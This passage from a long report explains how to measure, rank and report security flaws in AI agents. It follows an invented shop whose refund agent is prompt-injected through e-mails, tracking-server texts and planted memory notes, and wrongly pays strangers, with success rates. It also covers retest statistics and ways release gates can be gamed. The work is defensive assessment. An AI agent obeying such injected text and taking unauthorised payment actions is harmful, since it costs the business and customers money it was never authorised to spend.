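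Now suppose the exposed token lets anyone who finds it write status texts. The distance through the tracking server falls from two barriers to one. This drop shows that the token opens a path to the refund tool, which you can't see from the counts or the severity band because the token is only one occurrence of a Medium issue. The shop therefore has a reason to replace the token sooner than its severity alone would warrant.

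However, the barriers are not equally strong. A model that fails in 9% of attempts and an employee who rejects almost every false refund request each count as one barrier. The shop should list the barriers by name next to the distance, with a success rate for each one it has tested.

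## How technical teams use the measures

In the invented example, the assessors give the shop's engineers five issues. The issue behind the stranger's e-mail, that the agent obeys untrusted text as instructions, takes them 18 days to close. They have to reproduce the attack, decide how urgent it is, choose a repair and check that it works. Checking is difficult because the attack already failed 94% of the time before the repair.

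### What the record must contain

If testers record only that the agent refunded a stranger, an engineer may send the test e-mail once, see no refund, and close the issue. The record needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the test and get a similar success rate.

| Field | Entry for the injection issue |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Orchestrator version, fingerprint of the system prompt, tools and their permissions, temperature |
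| Model version | The provider's exact version name and the test date |
| Starting state | Empty long-term memory before every run |
| Attacks | 40 hostile e-mails, in a restricted folder |
| Runs | Five per e-mail, 200 in total; 12 successes, all from four e-mails |
| Judge | A program that reads the payment log and counts refunds to strangers' cards |
| Traces | Full logs of the 12 successes and some of the failures |
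| Severity | The CVSS 4.0 vector and its score, 8.7 |
| Affected components | Text enters through the e-mail reader, memory and tracking server; the flaw lies in the orchestrator; the refund tool pays |
| Proposed fix | Separate outside text from the shop's instructions |

Dehghantanha would add the random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Even with the seeds, nobody can reproduce the 6% if the shop's model provider withdraws the model version. The shop then has to measure the rate again on the new version before it can judge a repair.

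Traces help explain a successful attack. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) list the minimum contents of a trace in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of agent safety and security: the versions, the agent's plan, each tool call with its arguments and result, every permission check, and any human approval. In the shop's traces, an engineer would see the card number from the e-mail reappear in the refund request, with no check in between. Such logs also contain customers' names and addresses, so Qi and colleagues recommend removing private data and limiting access.

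They also suggest labelling each failure by the stage where it began: perceive, plan, act, reflect or learn. The stranger's refund fits both "perceive", which includes injections, and "act", which includes permission violations. The label also can't replace the field for affected components, because a stage is not a component.

### The report around the record

Qi and colleagues propose a six-part template for the whole assessment.

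| Part | What the shop would enter |
|---|---|
| System card | Components, model version, memory, safeguards, level of autonomy |
| Threat model | A stranger who can send e-mail but has not seen the system prompt |
| Test scenarios | Ordinary requests, hostile e-mails, hostile status texts, planted notes |
| Thresholds | The highest attack success rate (ASR) at which the shop will release a new version |
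| Test results | Success and refusal rates, with 95% intervals |
| Deployment plan | What the shop monitors, and when it goes back to the previous version |

The template makes a success rate much easier to interpret because it describes the attacker and the system in the same document. But it has no section for listing distinct issues, each with its severity and the person responsible. Elsewhere, the survey recommends a list of known issues, and the shop could attach its issue-by-component table and merging rule to that list. If the shop publishes the report, it could follow Qi and colleagues' advice to leave out the working attack texts.

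### SARIF

One of the 12 injection findings came from a code scanner. Many scanners can save their results in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), a common file format from the standards body OASIS. A SARIF file names the scanner and lists its results, usually with the rule that fired, a message, and the file and line number. Because these scanners share a format, one program can display results from several of them.

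Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, exports SARIF files that GitHub and the code editor VS Code can read, so the shop's developer would see the warning beside the line of code that inserts e-mail into the prompt.

SARIF suits the scanner's finding better than the other 11 findings. It was designed for tools that read code, and a hostile e-mail that works in three runs out of five has no line number. A team can add its own fields for the number of runs and the success rate, but other programs probably won't use them. It is simpler to keep one record for the issue and link the SARIF result to it. A common format also doesn't merge duplicates, so two scanners that report the same line still produce two findings.

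### What to repair first

The shop sorts its issues by severity band, then by spread (the number of components where an issue occurs), then by ASR. Suppose the testers measured these rates, each with an attack suited to the flaw:

| Order | Issue | Band | Spread | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SQL injection | Critical | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | Untrusted text obeyed | High | 3 | 6% |
| 3 | Missing ownership check | High | 2 | 90% |
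| 4 | Exposed token | Medium | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | Memory shared between customers | Medium | 1 | 30% |

Severity comes first because a flaw that can do little harm can usually wait, even if the attack works often. Spread comes next because one fix may remove several occurrences. The ASR comes last because it depends heavily on which attacks the testers tried, and because an attacker can make up for a low rate by trying repeatedly.

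This order is a sensible default, but it ranks the ownership check third, below an injection that works 6% of the time and may take weeks to repair. Almost any customer who tries can get past the ownership check, and a few lines in the shared code would repair it. An engineer who can make that repair in an hour should do it first. If the assessors had split the injection by entry path, each part would rank below the ownership check.

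### SSVC: a decision tree instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a few questions whose answers lead to a decision. In its original form, the decisions are Defer, Scheduled (repair during normal maintenance), Out-of-Cycle (repair sooner than that) and Immediate. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* explains that Defer means taking no action for now, but that many organizations will still want to repair such flaws within perhaps 90 days.

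A version for agents exists only as a draft. CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, which shares its name with OWASP's scoring system, has a complete decision table but a placeholder for an introduction. It asks whether attackers exploit the flaw, how autonomous the agent is, and how much damage a compromise could do. The middle question has three answers: "copilot", "specialist" and "prime mover". The shop's agent is a specialist, with considerable freedom inside one domain, so these nine of the table's 27 rows apply:

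| Exploitation | Contained damage | Significant damage | Critical damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known attack or method | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle |
| Public or well-known method | Scheduled | Out-of-Cycle | Out-of-Cycle |
| Active attacks | Out-of-Cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

The injection issue is rated Out-of-Cycle because prompt injection is a well-known method and false refunds could disrupt an important part of the business. An engineer can act on that rating more directly than on a score of 9.4, and can see which answer to dispute if they disagree.

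The draft is less useful for ranking flaws within one agent. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends assessing autonomy once for the whole system, and the question about damage also covers everything the agent can affect. Read literally, that question has the same answer for all five of the shop's issues, so only exploitation would distinguish them. None of the questions covers the success rate.

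Spektion says OWASP offers a calculator that combines AIVSS scores with SSVC outcomes. An ordinary SSVC tree may be the safer choice until the agent version is finished.

CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, has one with four outcomes, from Track to Act. A newer tree sets deadlines. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and allowed them to defer lower-risk ones. According to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the order covers federal civilian agencies but not their contractors. The shop can still borrow the four questions, which CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out:

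| Question | The stranger's e-mail |
|---|---|
| Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities? | No |
| Can untrusted people reach the system over a public network? | Yes |
| Can attackers reliably automate the attack? | Yes |
| Does the attacker gain partial or total control? | Partial |

These answers give a deadline of 14 days. The attack's success rate affects two of them. "Partial" includes flaws that give an attacker only a small chance of total control. An assessor might also say that nobody can "reliably" automate an attack that usually fails, which would extend the deadline to 60 days. "Yes" seems the better answer on automation, because a program can send thousands of e-mails and only one has to produce a refund.

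The first question works badly for the shop's own code, because CISA's list contains only flaws with a CVE identifier. If the shop finds real attacks in its logs, it should answer "yes" anyway, which shortens the deadline to three days.

### Repair the flaw or restrict the agent

The shop should patch flaws that a patch can remove, such as the SQL injection. For prompt injection, it should also limit what the agent can do if an injection succeeds, as OWASP recommends for flaws whose AIVSS score comes mostly from the agent's capabilities.

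For the injection issue, the engineers do both. On day 2 they restrict the refund tool so that it returns money only to the card that paid for the order. On day 9 they release a new orchestrator that keeps outside text apart from the shop's instructions. Each change should move a different measure:

| Change | What should move | What should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the SQL injection | Its occurrences fall from one to zero | The results for the other issues |
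| Separate outside text in the orchestrator | The agent requests fewer wrongful refunds | The harm from each success |
| Refund only the original card | Payments to strangers stop; severity falls | How often the agent requests a wrongful refund |

After the restriction, a hostile e-mail can still trigger a refund the real customer never requested. The harm to integrity falls from high to low, which lowers the CVSS score from 8.7 to 6.9 (Medium). The model is as easy to deceive as before, so if the agent also requests far fewer wrongful refunds after this change alone, the engineers should suspect that something else in the test has changed.

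The issue stays open after day 2, because an e-mail can still make the agent look up an address or save a false note.

### Checking a repair when attacks usually fail

To check the orchestrator, the testers have to switch off the new card rule in a test copy. Otherwise the rule would block every payment to a stranger, and the test would show no such payments even if the orchestrator had not improved.

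Suppose they then run 20 attacks and none succeeds. With a success rate of 6%, an unrepaired agent would produce the same result 29% of the time, since 0.94²⁰ is about 0.29. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ruling out a rate of p or higher at 95% confidence requires enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

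| Success rate to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% (one of the four effective e-mails) | 4 |
| 9% (attacks by e-mail) | 32 |
| 6% (the original test) | 49 |
| 4% (attacks through the tracking server) | 74 |
| 2% (attacks through memory) | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Testers can rule out the old 6% rate after 49 clean runs, and a rate of 1% or more after 299. The attack may still work after 49 clean runs. If the repair had only reduced the rate to 2%, testers would still see 49 clean runs about 37% of the time.

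The runs also have to be independent. The effective e-mails made up a tenth of the original set and worked 60% of the time. If the testers wrote ten similar new e-mails and sent each one five times, an unrepaired agent would have about a 35% chance of passing all 50 runs, because the ten e-mails might not include an effective one. Sending 49 different e-mails once each avoids this problem.

The testers should also replay the four e-mails that worked before, which takes only four clean runs each. They still need the new texts, because a filter that blocked only the exact sentences in the old e-mails would pass the replay. They also need a separate set of runs for each of the three entry points.

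In the invented example, no attacks succeed in the e-mail and tracking-server tests, but two of the 149 attacks through memory do. The new orchestrator separates incoming messages but treats saved notes as trusted. The engineers extend the separation to saved notes on day 16, and no attacks succeed in a full retest with new texts on day 18.

A repair must remove the vulnerability without breaking the agent's normal functions, and it can pass tests for one but fail tests for the other. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined AI-written repairs of vulnerabilities in which an attack passes through a model's output. Between 27.1% and 44.4% of the failed attempts passed the tests of normal functions but left the vulnerability exploitable, so a team that ran only those tests would have accepted them.

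### Why an adaptive attacker weakens the result

Like a confidence interval, the formula covers only attacks similar to the ones the testers tried. A real attacker studies the agent, notices what the repair blocks, and writes a different attack. Even 299 clean runs don't establish an upper limit on the success rate of an attack written to get around the new orchestrator. CAISI's tailored attacks raised a success rate from 11% to 81%.

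Larger samples don't solve this. The shop would learn more by showing the repair to a skilled tester and giving them a few days to defeat it. The record should then state how long the tester tried and what access they had, such as "no success in three days with the source code," because a count of runs doesn't show how much effort the repair withstood.

### Release gates

A release gate is an automatic check that stops a new version from going live if a measure crosses a threshold. Agent Audit has a setting that fails a build whenever the scan finds a high-severity flaw. The scan takes about a second, so a team can run it on every change. But Agent Audit doesn't run injection attacks, so a version with twice the old ASR could pass.

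Qi and colleagues propose a sequence of gates:

| Gate | Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Replay past incidents and known attacks | No serious incident recurs, no policy violation |
| Stress test | Attack the agent in a simulation or sandbox | ASR and catastrophic events below set limits, no serious data leak |
| Limited release | Run it without side effects, or for a few users | Few anomalies, automatic return to the old version after a violation |

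One possible limit on the rate of catastrophic events in risky scenarios is 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that a release is below this limit would take 2,995 runs without a catastrophic event, or about 50 hours if each run takes a minute. Few teams will do this for a small change to a prompt, so a release gate with this limit is likely to use too few runs.

Dehghantanha suggests blocking a release if the Unsafe Action Rate rises by more than two percentage points on any attack route, and elsewhere gives 100 trials per route as an example. That is too few trials to apply the threshold reliably. If the true rate stays at 6%, 100 trials will produce nine or more violations about 15% of the time, and the rule will block a harmless release. With three such routes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 38%. If the true rate on one route rises to 10%, the rule will miss the increase about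 a third of the time.

Release gates are also easy to game by changing the attacks in the test. Suppose the shop blocks any release with an ASR of 5% or more. The original agent fails because 12 of 200 attack runs succeed, an ASR of 6%. Adding 200 runs of attacks that never work would lower the ASR to 3%, and the agent would pass. Removing the four effective e-mails instead would lower it to zero. A team can also repeat a test until the agent passes. If a test has 49 runs and allows no successful attacks, an agent with a 6% ASR has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

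Scanner gates have similar loopholes. Agent Audit lets a team exclude folders, switch off rules, and compare each scan with an earlier one so that old warnings don't overwhelm developers. Each feature is useful but can also let a serious flaw through.

A release gate can lose its value even if nobody cheats. Qi and colleagues warn that developers who keep testing against the same public attacks may end up with an agent that resists only those attacks. They recommend using hidden test sets and replacing the attacks regularly. But a team that replaces all its attacks can no longer compare versions. One solution is to keep a fixed set for comparison and add a fresh set for each release, written by someone who isn't responsible for the release date. The team should also set the number of runs in advance and record every attempt, including the failed ones.

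A closed issue can return. OWASP recommends a new assessment after any material change, such as a new tool, model or memory store. The shop therefore adds the four e-mails and two notes that succeeded to its regression tests and replays them whenever the provider updates the model.

### Time to fix and Patch Half-Life

Time to fix is the time from the report of an issue to a verified repair in the live system. For the injection issue, the dates are:

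| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A tester reports the refund |
| 2 | The refund tool pays only the original card |
| 9 | The new orchestrator goes live |
| 11 | The retest finds two successes through memory |
| 16 | The extended repair goes live |
| 18 | The full retest is clean, and the shop closes the issue |

The time to fix is 18 days. A team that measured only to the first release would report nine days, even though the agent was still vulnerable. The team should report the two days to the card rule separately, because that change stopped the theft.

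The median time to close an issue can mislead because it leaves out issues that are still open. If a team closed four issues after 1, 3, 4 and 18 days, the median is 3.5 days, even if a fifth has been open for two months. Reports should give the age of every open issue beside the median.

Two measures with similar names cover shorter periods. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes an automated system for finding and repairing flaws, defines Time-to-Patch as the time an AI agent needs to write a patch. This excludes release and retesting, which took up much of the shop's 18 days. Dehghantanha's Time-to-Contain runs from the start of an incident until a person or an automatic switch stops it. The shop can measure this in a drill by sending the agent into a harmless endless loop and timing the shutdown.

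When many organizations run the same software, one date no longer describes the repair. Dehghantanha defines Patch Half-Life as the time until half of the vulnerable deployments are no longer vulnerable. If N(t) is the number still vulnerable at time t, and t₀ is the starting date, the half-life is the smallest Δt for which

N(t₀ + Δt) = N(t₀) / 2

If 1,000 shops use the same open-source orchestrator and 500 of them have installed the repair after 12 days, the half-life is 12 days. This doesn't mean that another 250 will install it in the next 12 days, and the slowest shops may never update. Calculating the half-life also requires knowing how many copies are still vulnerable. A company that hosts all its customers' agents can count the vulnerable copies, but the maintainers of an open-source project usually don't know who has installed their software.

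## Summary figures for executives

An engineer needs to know which code to change, while the shop's managing director makes decisions such as whether the agent may keep paying refunds, each of which requires a different figure.

| Decision | What the director needs to know | Most useful figure |
|---|---|---|
| Release a version | Whether any open flaw is too serious to go live with | Open Critical issues, and the attack success rate (ASR) against a limit chosen in advance |
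| Restrict the agent | How much one successful attack could take | The largest refund the agent can pay without approval |
| Fund a repair | How much loss the repair would prevent | Expected loss avoided per dollar |
| Accept a risk | What stays open, and who answers for it | Open issues with their age and owner |

Many tools instead put a single overall score at the top of the report. Suppose the assessors revise two severity bands before the shop calculates its overall score. The SQL injection drops from Critical to High because the database account it uses has few rights. The missing ownership check rises from High to Critical because almost any customer can use it to take other people's refunds. The other injection issue stays High, and the shared memory and the exposed token stay Medium.

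### Five ways to compress the same issues

The shop gives each Critical issue 25 points, each High issue 10 and each Medium issue 3.

| Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Totals by severity band | 1 Critical, 2 High, 2 Medium | Several numbers to compare instead of one |
| Worst case | Critical | Ignores everything below the worst issue |
| Mean | 10.2 points per issue | Can rise after a repair |
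| Weighted sum | 51 points | Treats many small flaws as equal to a big one |
| Deduction from 100 | 49 | The same, and it cannot fall below 0 |

The mean is the worst of these summary figures. If the shop replaces the exposed token, the agent is safer, but the mean rises from 10.2 to 12 because a minor issue has left the list. OWASP also warns against averaging ordinal scores. Hitachi uses both an average and a worst case in its reports on a company's computers. The average shows the trend, while a single computer in Critical status lowers the current assessment. The two can therefore differ, and readers need to know why.

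A weighted sum must set how many less severe issues count as much as one more severe issue. Fortinet's *Appendix D* explicitly states that one vulnerability with a score of 10 is as alarming as ten with a score of 1. Under the shop's weights, nine Medium issues outweigh one Critical issue. An agent with 17 Medium issues would score 49 and an agent with two Critical issues would score 50, so the second would look slightly safer.

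The deduction score also depends on whether the shop counts issues, occurrences or findings:

| Count | Ownership check (25) | Injection (10) | SQL injection (10) | Shared memory (3) | Exposed token (3) | Points deducted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issues | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 49 |
| Occurrences | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 96 | 4 |
| Findings | 3 | 12 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 224 | 0 |

Counting findings makes the score depend on testing effort and hides progress. If the shop closed the whole injection issue, 104 points would remain and the score would still be 0. Counting issues avoids both problems, although the result still depends on how the assessors merge findings.

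### Other scoring rules

There are no standard weights. One open-source auditing program deducts 15 points for a Critical finding, 8 for High, 3 for Medium and 1 for Low (*secureops_core/scoring.rs*, docs.rs). With those weights, the shop's five issues would score 63 instead of 49.

Tencent Cloud's score for servers caps the total deduction for each severity level. Each critical or high-risk vulnerability deducts 10 points, up to 20 in total, and each medium-risk one deducts 3, up to 10. Under these rules, the shop would score 74 if it counted issues and 71 if it counted findings. The caps make the score much less sensitive to duplicates, but a third critical or high-risk vulnerability doesn't lower it.

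Nethermind's *How Your Security Scan Score is Calculated* sets the score's possible range by the worst open finding. An open high-severity finding keeps the score between 10 and 69, however clean the rest of the code is, so fixing many minor flaws can't hide a serious one. Nethermind also warns that false positives lower the score, and users can exclude them. A report should list those exclusions, since a user could also exclude a real flaw.

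A clean result from a small test is another difficulty. Praetorian's *Security Scorecard Grade*, a design still in progress, pulls the score towards 70 when an organization has few assets:

Confidence = (assets + 1) / (assets + 10)

Final score = confidence × score + (1 − confidence) × 70

If the shop's eight components count as assets, the confidence is 9/18, or 0.5. A scan that found nothing would then score 85, a B, instead of 100. But the same rule would raise a score of 0 to 35, which seems wrong, because a confirmed Critical flaw is just as real in a small system.

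Some proposed scores are based on test results instead of flaws. In slides from the IETF, an internet standards body, the score for each security metric is the percentage of its test cases that the agent passes. If each of the shop's 200 hostile e-mail runs is a test case, the agent passes 188 and scores 94 for prompt injection. A director would probably consider 94 a good score, even though the agent paid a stranger 12 times.

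### AI-Infra-Guard's deduction score

*Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source red-teaming framework from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. It tests four layers: the infrastructure, the tools and protocols, the agent's behaviour, and the model. Each module produces a list of issues and an aggregate score. The infrastructure score starts from a clean baseline and loses points for each finding according to its severity. Yang and colleagues don't give the point values, so readers cannot recalculate a score from the paper.

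The findings behind the infrastructure score also vary in how strong their evidence is. The scanner verifies some exposures directly, for example by fetching a configuration file that should be private, and infers others from a program's version. For 87 of its 1,443 vulnerability rules, it reports a flaw whenever the program is present, and it does the same under other rules when it cannot read the version. This is useful for a first scan because it misses fewer flaws. But if the deduction depends only on severity, a flaw that the operator has already patched can lower the score as much as a verified one.

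The module for agent behaviour has a different bias because it stops looking for a type of flaw once it confirms one instance, to save money on calls to the agent. Its count is therefore the number of types of flaw it found, and there may be several leaks where it reports one. The model module measures how often jailbreaks succeed. Averaging the four scores would mix quantities with different meanings, so an executive should see them separately.

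### Palo Alto Networks' executive report

Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Agent Report* describes two exports from the same test, a spreadsheet of every attack for practitioners and a PDF for executives. The PDF contains a written summary of the test configuration, the main risks and their implications. Its headline figures are the overall attack success rate (ASR), a Risk Score, how many goals the attacker attempted and how many it achieved.

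The attacker is an AI agent that starts with simple techniques and moves on to harder ones. The Risk Score takes into account how many goals the attacker achieved, how many techniques it needed and how complex they were. This is an advantage over the ASR, which has no clear relation to the attacker's effort per goal. Suppose an attacker with ten goals makes 200 attacks, and 12 of them succeed, achieving six of the goals. The ASR is 6%, but the attacker achieved 60% of its goals, and the second figure is more informative for deciding whether to release the agent being tested.

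The attack success rate (ASR) leaves out attacks that end in an error and counts a conversation of several turns as one attack. If 50 of 200 attacks end in errors and 12 succeed, the ASR is 12 out of 150, or 8%.

Users can change a verdict they think is wrong and have the scores recalculated. The exports include the original verdict, the correction, the user's identity and the time, so a director can check whether a better score came from repairs or from edited verdicts.

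Palo Alto Networks' *Risk Severity Calculations* describes another of the company's products, which gives each agent a single label from Low to Critical. A business with many agents can use these labels to choose which to examine first, but it needs more information to decide what to restrict.

### What makes a trend meaningful

Suppose the shop closes its Critical issue and both High issues, then repeats the assessment three months later. Only the two Medium issues remain from the first assessment, so the score should rise from 49 to 94. But the shop has also added a returns tool, and the testers use new attacks. They find two new High issues, so the score is 74.

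Both results are useful. The 94 measures the repairs because it covers the same components and attacks as before, but it leaves out the new flaws. The 74 includes those flaws and describes the agent that customers use today, though on its own it understates the engineers' progress.

Readers can interpret a trend only if each report discloses:

| Item | How a change could mislead |
|---|---|
| Scope | Leaving out a component removes its flaws from the score |
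| Merging rule | The same agent scores 49 by issue and 4 by occurrence |
| Attack set | Better attacks find more flaws in unchanged software |
| Model version | An update can change how the agent responds to an attack |

The version of the scoring tool belongs in the report too. According to Tencent's release list, AI-Infra-Guard gained 26 attack methods on 21 May 2026 and more than 600 vulnerability rules on 28 May, then switched to an "absolute deduction model" for scoring on 11 June. In March, the release notes in NewReleases' *Tencent/AI-Infra-Guard v4.1* recorded a correction to how the scoring function handles severity labels. These are probably improvements, but a company that compared its April and June scores could not tell how much of the difference came from changes to its own agent.

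The score also depends on which model the scanner uses. Yang and colleagues ran their skill scanner with nine models on the same benchmark. It wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless skills with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18.7% with GPT 5.5. If a company had 100 harmless skills and each false alarm took 3 points off a starting score of 100, it would score about 96 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 44 with GPT 5.5.

If any of these items changes, the organization can either run the old and new methods side by side once or start a new trend line. Joining the old and new trend lines without a note is misleading.

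### Expected loss

Executives need a monetary figure to decide whether a repair is worth paying for. In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) show how to derive one from attack results. They built a question-answering service on a small DeepSeek-R1 model, gave it 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers to search, and attacked it with Garak, an automated testing tool.

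They estimated the chance of success for each type of attack with Laplace's rule, where s is the number of successes and n the number of attempts:

P = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule avoids estimates of exactly 0% or 100%. Each type also had an assumed lowest, most likely and highest loss, based on IBM's 2024 report on data breaches. A program then simulated 10,000 attacks. For each one, it determined at random whether the attack succeeded and, if so, drew a loss from a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls to zero at the lowest and highest values.

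Moulton and colleagues compared three protections. Access control kept the personal data out of the search, redaction removed names and numbers from retrieved text, and an output filter (NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails) checked the finished answer.

| Attack | Successes without protection | Assumed loss (lowest / likeliest / highest) | Expected loss | With access control | With redaction | With output filter |
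|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of personal data | 50/50 | $5,000 / $50,000 / $500,000 | $181,223 | $3,157 | $3,685 | $180,077 |
| Instructions hidden in retrieved text | 160/160 | $1,000 / $20,000 / $200,000 | $73,310 | $8,856 | $73,043 | $73,048 |
| Prompt injection | 500/500 | $1,000 / $10,000 / $150,000 | $53,718 | $94 | $53,682 | $53,613 |
| Making the model repeat a text | 138/180 | $100 / $1,000 / $10,000 | $2,863 | $3,021 | $2,807 | $2,894 |
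| Attacks written by another model | 1/25 | $500 / $5,000 / $100,000 | $2,598 | $3,838 | $1,208 | $2,624 |
| Total | | | $313,712 | $18,966 | $134,425 | $312,256 |

The return on control (RoC) is the reduction in expected loss divided by the cost of the protection:

RoC = (expected loss without it − expected loss with it) / cost

At $30,000 per protection, the published returns are 9.83 for access control, 5.97 for redaction and 0.05 for the output filter. A return below 1 means the protection costs more than it saves.

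The average loss can be calculated without a simulation. The mean of a triangular distribution is the sum of its minimum, most likely and maximum values divided by three, so the expected loss from leaked data is about 0.98 × $185,000, or $181,000. The simulation is useful for showing how large the loss could be. Under the same assumptions, a leak attack has about an 18% chance of costing more than $300,000, which may matter more to a small company than the average.

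The calculation's main weakness is that it leaves out how often attacks happen. The expected losses are per attack, but the $30,000 is an annual cost, so the returns hold only if each type of attack happens once a year. If each type happened once in 20 years, access control would save about $14,700 a year and its return would fall to 0.49.

The costs and losses are uncertain too. Moulton and colleagues chose the same cost for all three protections to compare their effects, so the returns only rank the protections and can't support a budget. Doubling the highest assumed loss from leaked data to $1 million would add about $163,000 to the total.

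The access control result also needs checking. Moulton and colleagues modelled access control by making the personal data inaccessible to everyone, so the test doesn't show whether authorized users could still do their work. It is also unclear why hiding that data would reduce successful prompt injections from 500 to 0. They describe the control elsewhere as refusing or rewriting requests before they reach the model, which could explain the drop but is a different protection. They tested only one small model, which is old by 2026 standards.

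The shop can apply the method to its own test, in which 12 of 200 attacks succeeded, giving a Laplace estimate of 13/202, or 6.4%. Suppose a false refund costs at least $20, most likely $80 and at most $500, which average $200. Each hostile e-mail then costs the shop about $13 on average. Requiring an employee's approval would cost $20,000 a year and prevent 90% of the losses.

| Hostile e-mails a year | Expected loss without approval | Loss avoided | RoC |
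|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $640 | $580 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | $64,400 | $57,900 | 2.9 |

The decision depends almost entirely on a number that testing the agent can't provide. An attacker who found an effective e-mail and kept sending it would also do far more damage, because such e-mails worked 60% of the time. The shop should therefore show the director a range of outcomes and the assumptions behind each.

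### Metrics for a board

A board oversees a whole company, so a list of issues in one agent is usually too detailed for it. Koch (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*, proposes eight minimum metrics:

- the share of privileged and high-risk users whose login resists phishing
- the median and 95th percentile of the time taken to patch flaws that attackers already exploit
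- internet-facing systems with no owner or patch deadline
- powerful accounts that belong to software, and outdated passwords or keys
- how often backups restore successfully, and how long critical services take to return
- build and hosting systems that run untrusted code
- AI agents in live use, with their owners, permissions, tools and audit status
- the average time to detect and contain a stolen identity

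Only one of Koch's eight metrics is specifically about agents, and none is an attack success rate or an overall security score. This choice makes sense for a board, which can insist that every agent has an owner and an audit but cannot judge whether a 6% attack success rate is good. The number of agents is neither good nor bad in itself, so a board should look at how many lack an owner, have unnecessary permissions or have never been assessed.

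The 95th percentile of repair time is a useful addition to the median because it shows slow repairs that the median can hide. If a company patches most systems in three days but one in ten takes 90 days, the median is only three days, but the 95th percentile shows that attackers have 90 days to exploit some systems.

Koch, an independent researcher, derived the list from public reports and didn't test whether companies that track these metrics suffer fewer attacks. The list is a reasonable starting point for discussion, but a company that depends heavily on agents would need more detail.

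### AIRQ ratings for products

Executives who are choosing an agent to buy may come across AIRQ, a rating of agent products from the security company Adversa AI. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* gives each product three scores. Attack surface (A, from 1 to 10) measures how easily someone can compromise it, blast radius (B, from 1 to 10) how much damage would follow, and defence controls (D, from 0 to 15) how well it protects itself. The formula combines them:

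AIRQ = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

A higher result is supposed to be better. Adversa AI labels 6 or more "Minimal Risk" and anything below 3 "Critical Risk". But the result is proportional to the blast radius, so giving an agent more power to do damage improves its rating. For an invented agent:

| Version | A | B | D | AIRQ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 4 | 5 | 3.38 | High risk |
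| Better defences | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4.00 | Medium risk |
| Twice the blast radius, original defences | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.75 | Minimal risk |
| Half the blast radius, original defences | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1.69 | Critical risk |

This is partly deliberate. Adversa AI says the score measures "AI Risk Appetite", the amount of capability an organization can adopt, and that it penalizes reduced capability even when defences are good. That may be useful to a buyer who wants a powerful agent, but "Minimal Risk" is a misleading label for it. Executives are better off using the three separate scores instead of the combined one.

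Adversa AI also sorts products into four groups by attack surface and defences. "Exposed Giants", for example, have an attack surface of at least 5 and defences below 7. This grouping is more useful because a large blast radius doesn't count in a product's favour.

An automated process scores each product from public evidence, and people review flagged results and approve the final list. The scores describe the default configuration, so they do not reflect an approval step that a buyer adds. Published attacks raise a product's attack-surface score, which can make a well-studied product look worse than a less-studied one. Adversa AI acknowledges that two raters may reach different base scores, and that strong defences in closed products can score low because outsiders cannot verify them.

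### Cobalt's figures

Executives also want to know how their results compare with other companies'. Cobalt, which sells penetration tests (authorized attacks on a customer's systems), publishes figures they can use for comparison. *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that 32% of Cobalt's findings in AI and LLM systems in 2026 were high-risk, compared with about 12% in ordinary software. Customers had resolved 38.4% of the high-risk AI findings, the lowest rate for any type of system.

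The test data cover more than 2,700 organizations, and the Cyentia Institute analysed them independently, according to TechIntelPro's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in Last Year* (2026), which carries Cobalt's press release. The sample is large but not random, because it contains only companies that paid Cobalt for a test. Those companies chose which systems to submit and may have picked the AI systems that worried them most. Cobalt also has an interest in alarming figures because it sells the tests.

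The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't show that AI systems have more serious flaws. If three of an AI system's nine findings are high-risk, that is 33%, while six of 50 in a web application is only 12% but twice as many serious flaws.

Median repair time can be a misleading trend because it leaves out flaws that are still open. In Cobalt's data, the median time to resolve a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026, which looks like worse performance, but the share of findings that customers resolved also rose by 17 percentage points. Cobalt says teams had previously repaired only the easy flaws and were now repairing harder ones too. This is plausible, but slower work on easy repairs could also produce these figures. A better trend would be the share of all high-risk findings resolved within a fixed period, such as 30 days.

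In a separate survey, 57% of executives said their organization consistently meets its deadlines for repairs, compared with 15% of the practitioners who do the work. The press release calls the executives "C-suite executives", while Cobalt's article uses the broader term "security leaders". The two groups may work at different companies, so the gap doesn't prove that the executives are wrong. It is still a good reason to use the dates in the issue records, rather than managers' answers, to calculate how often repairs meet their deadlines.

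### One score or several figures

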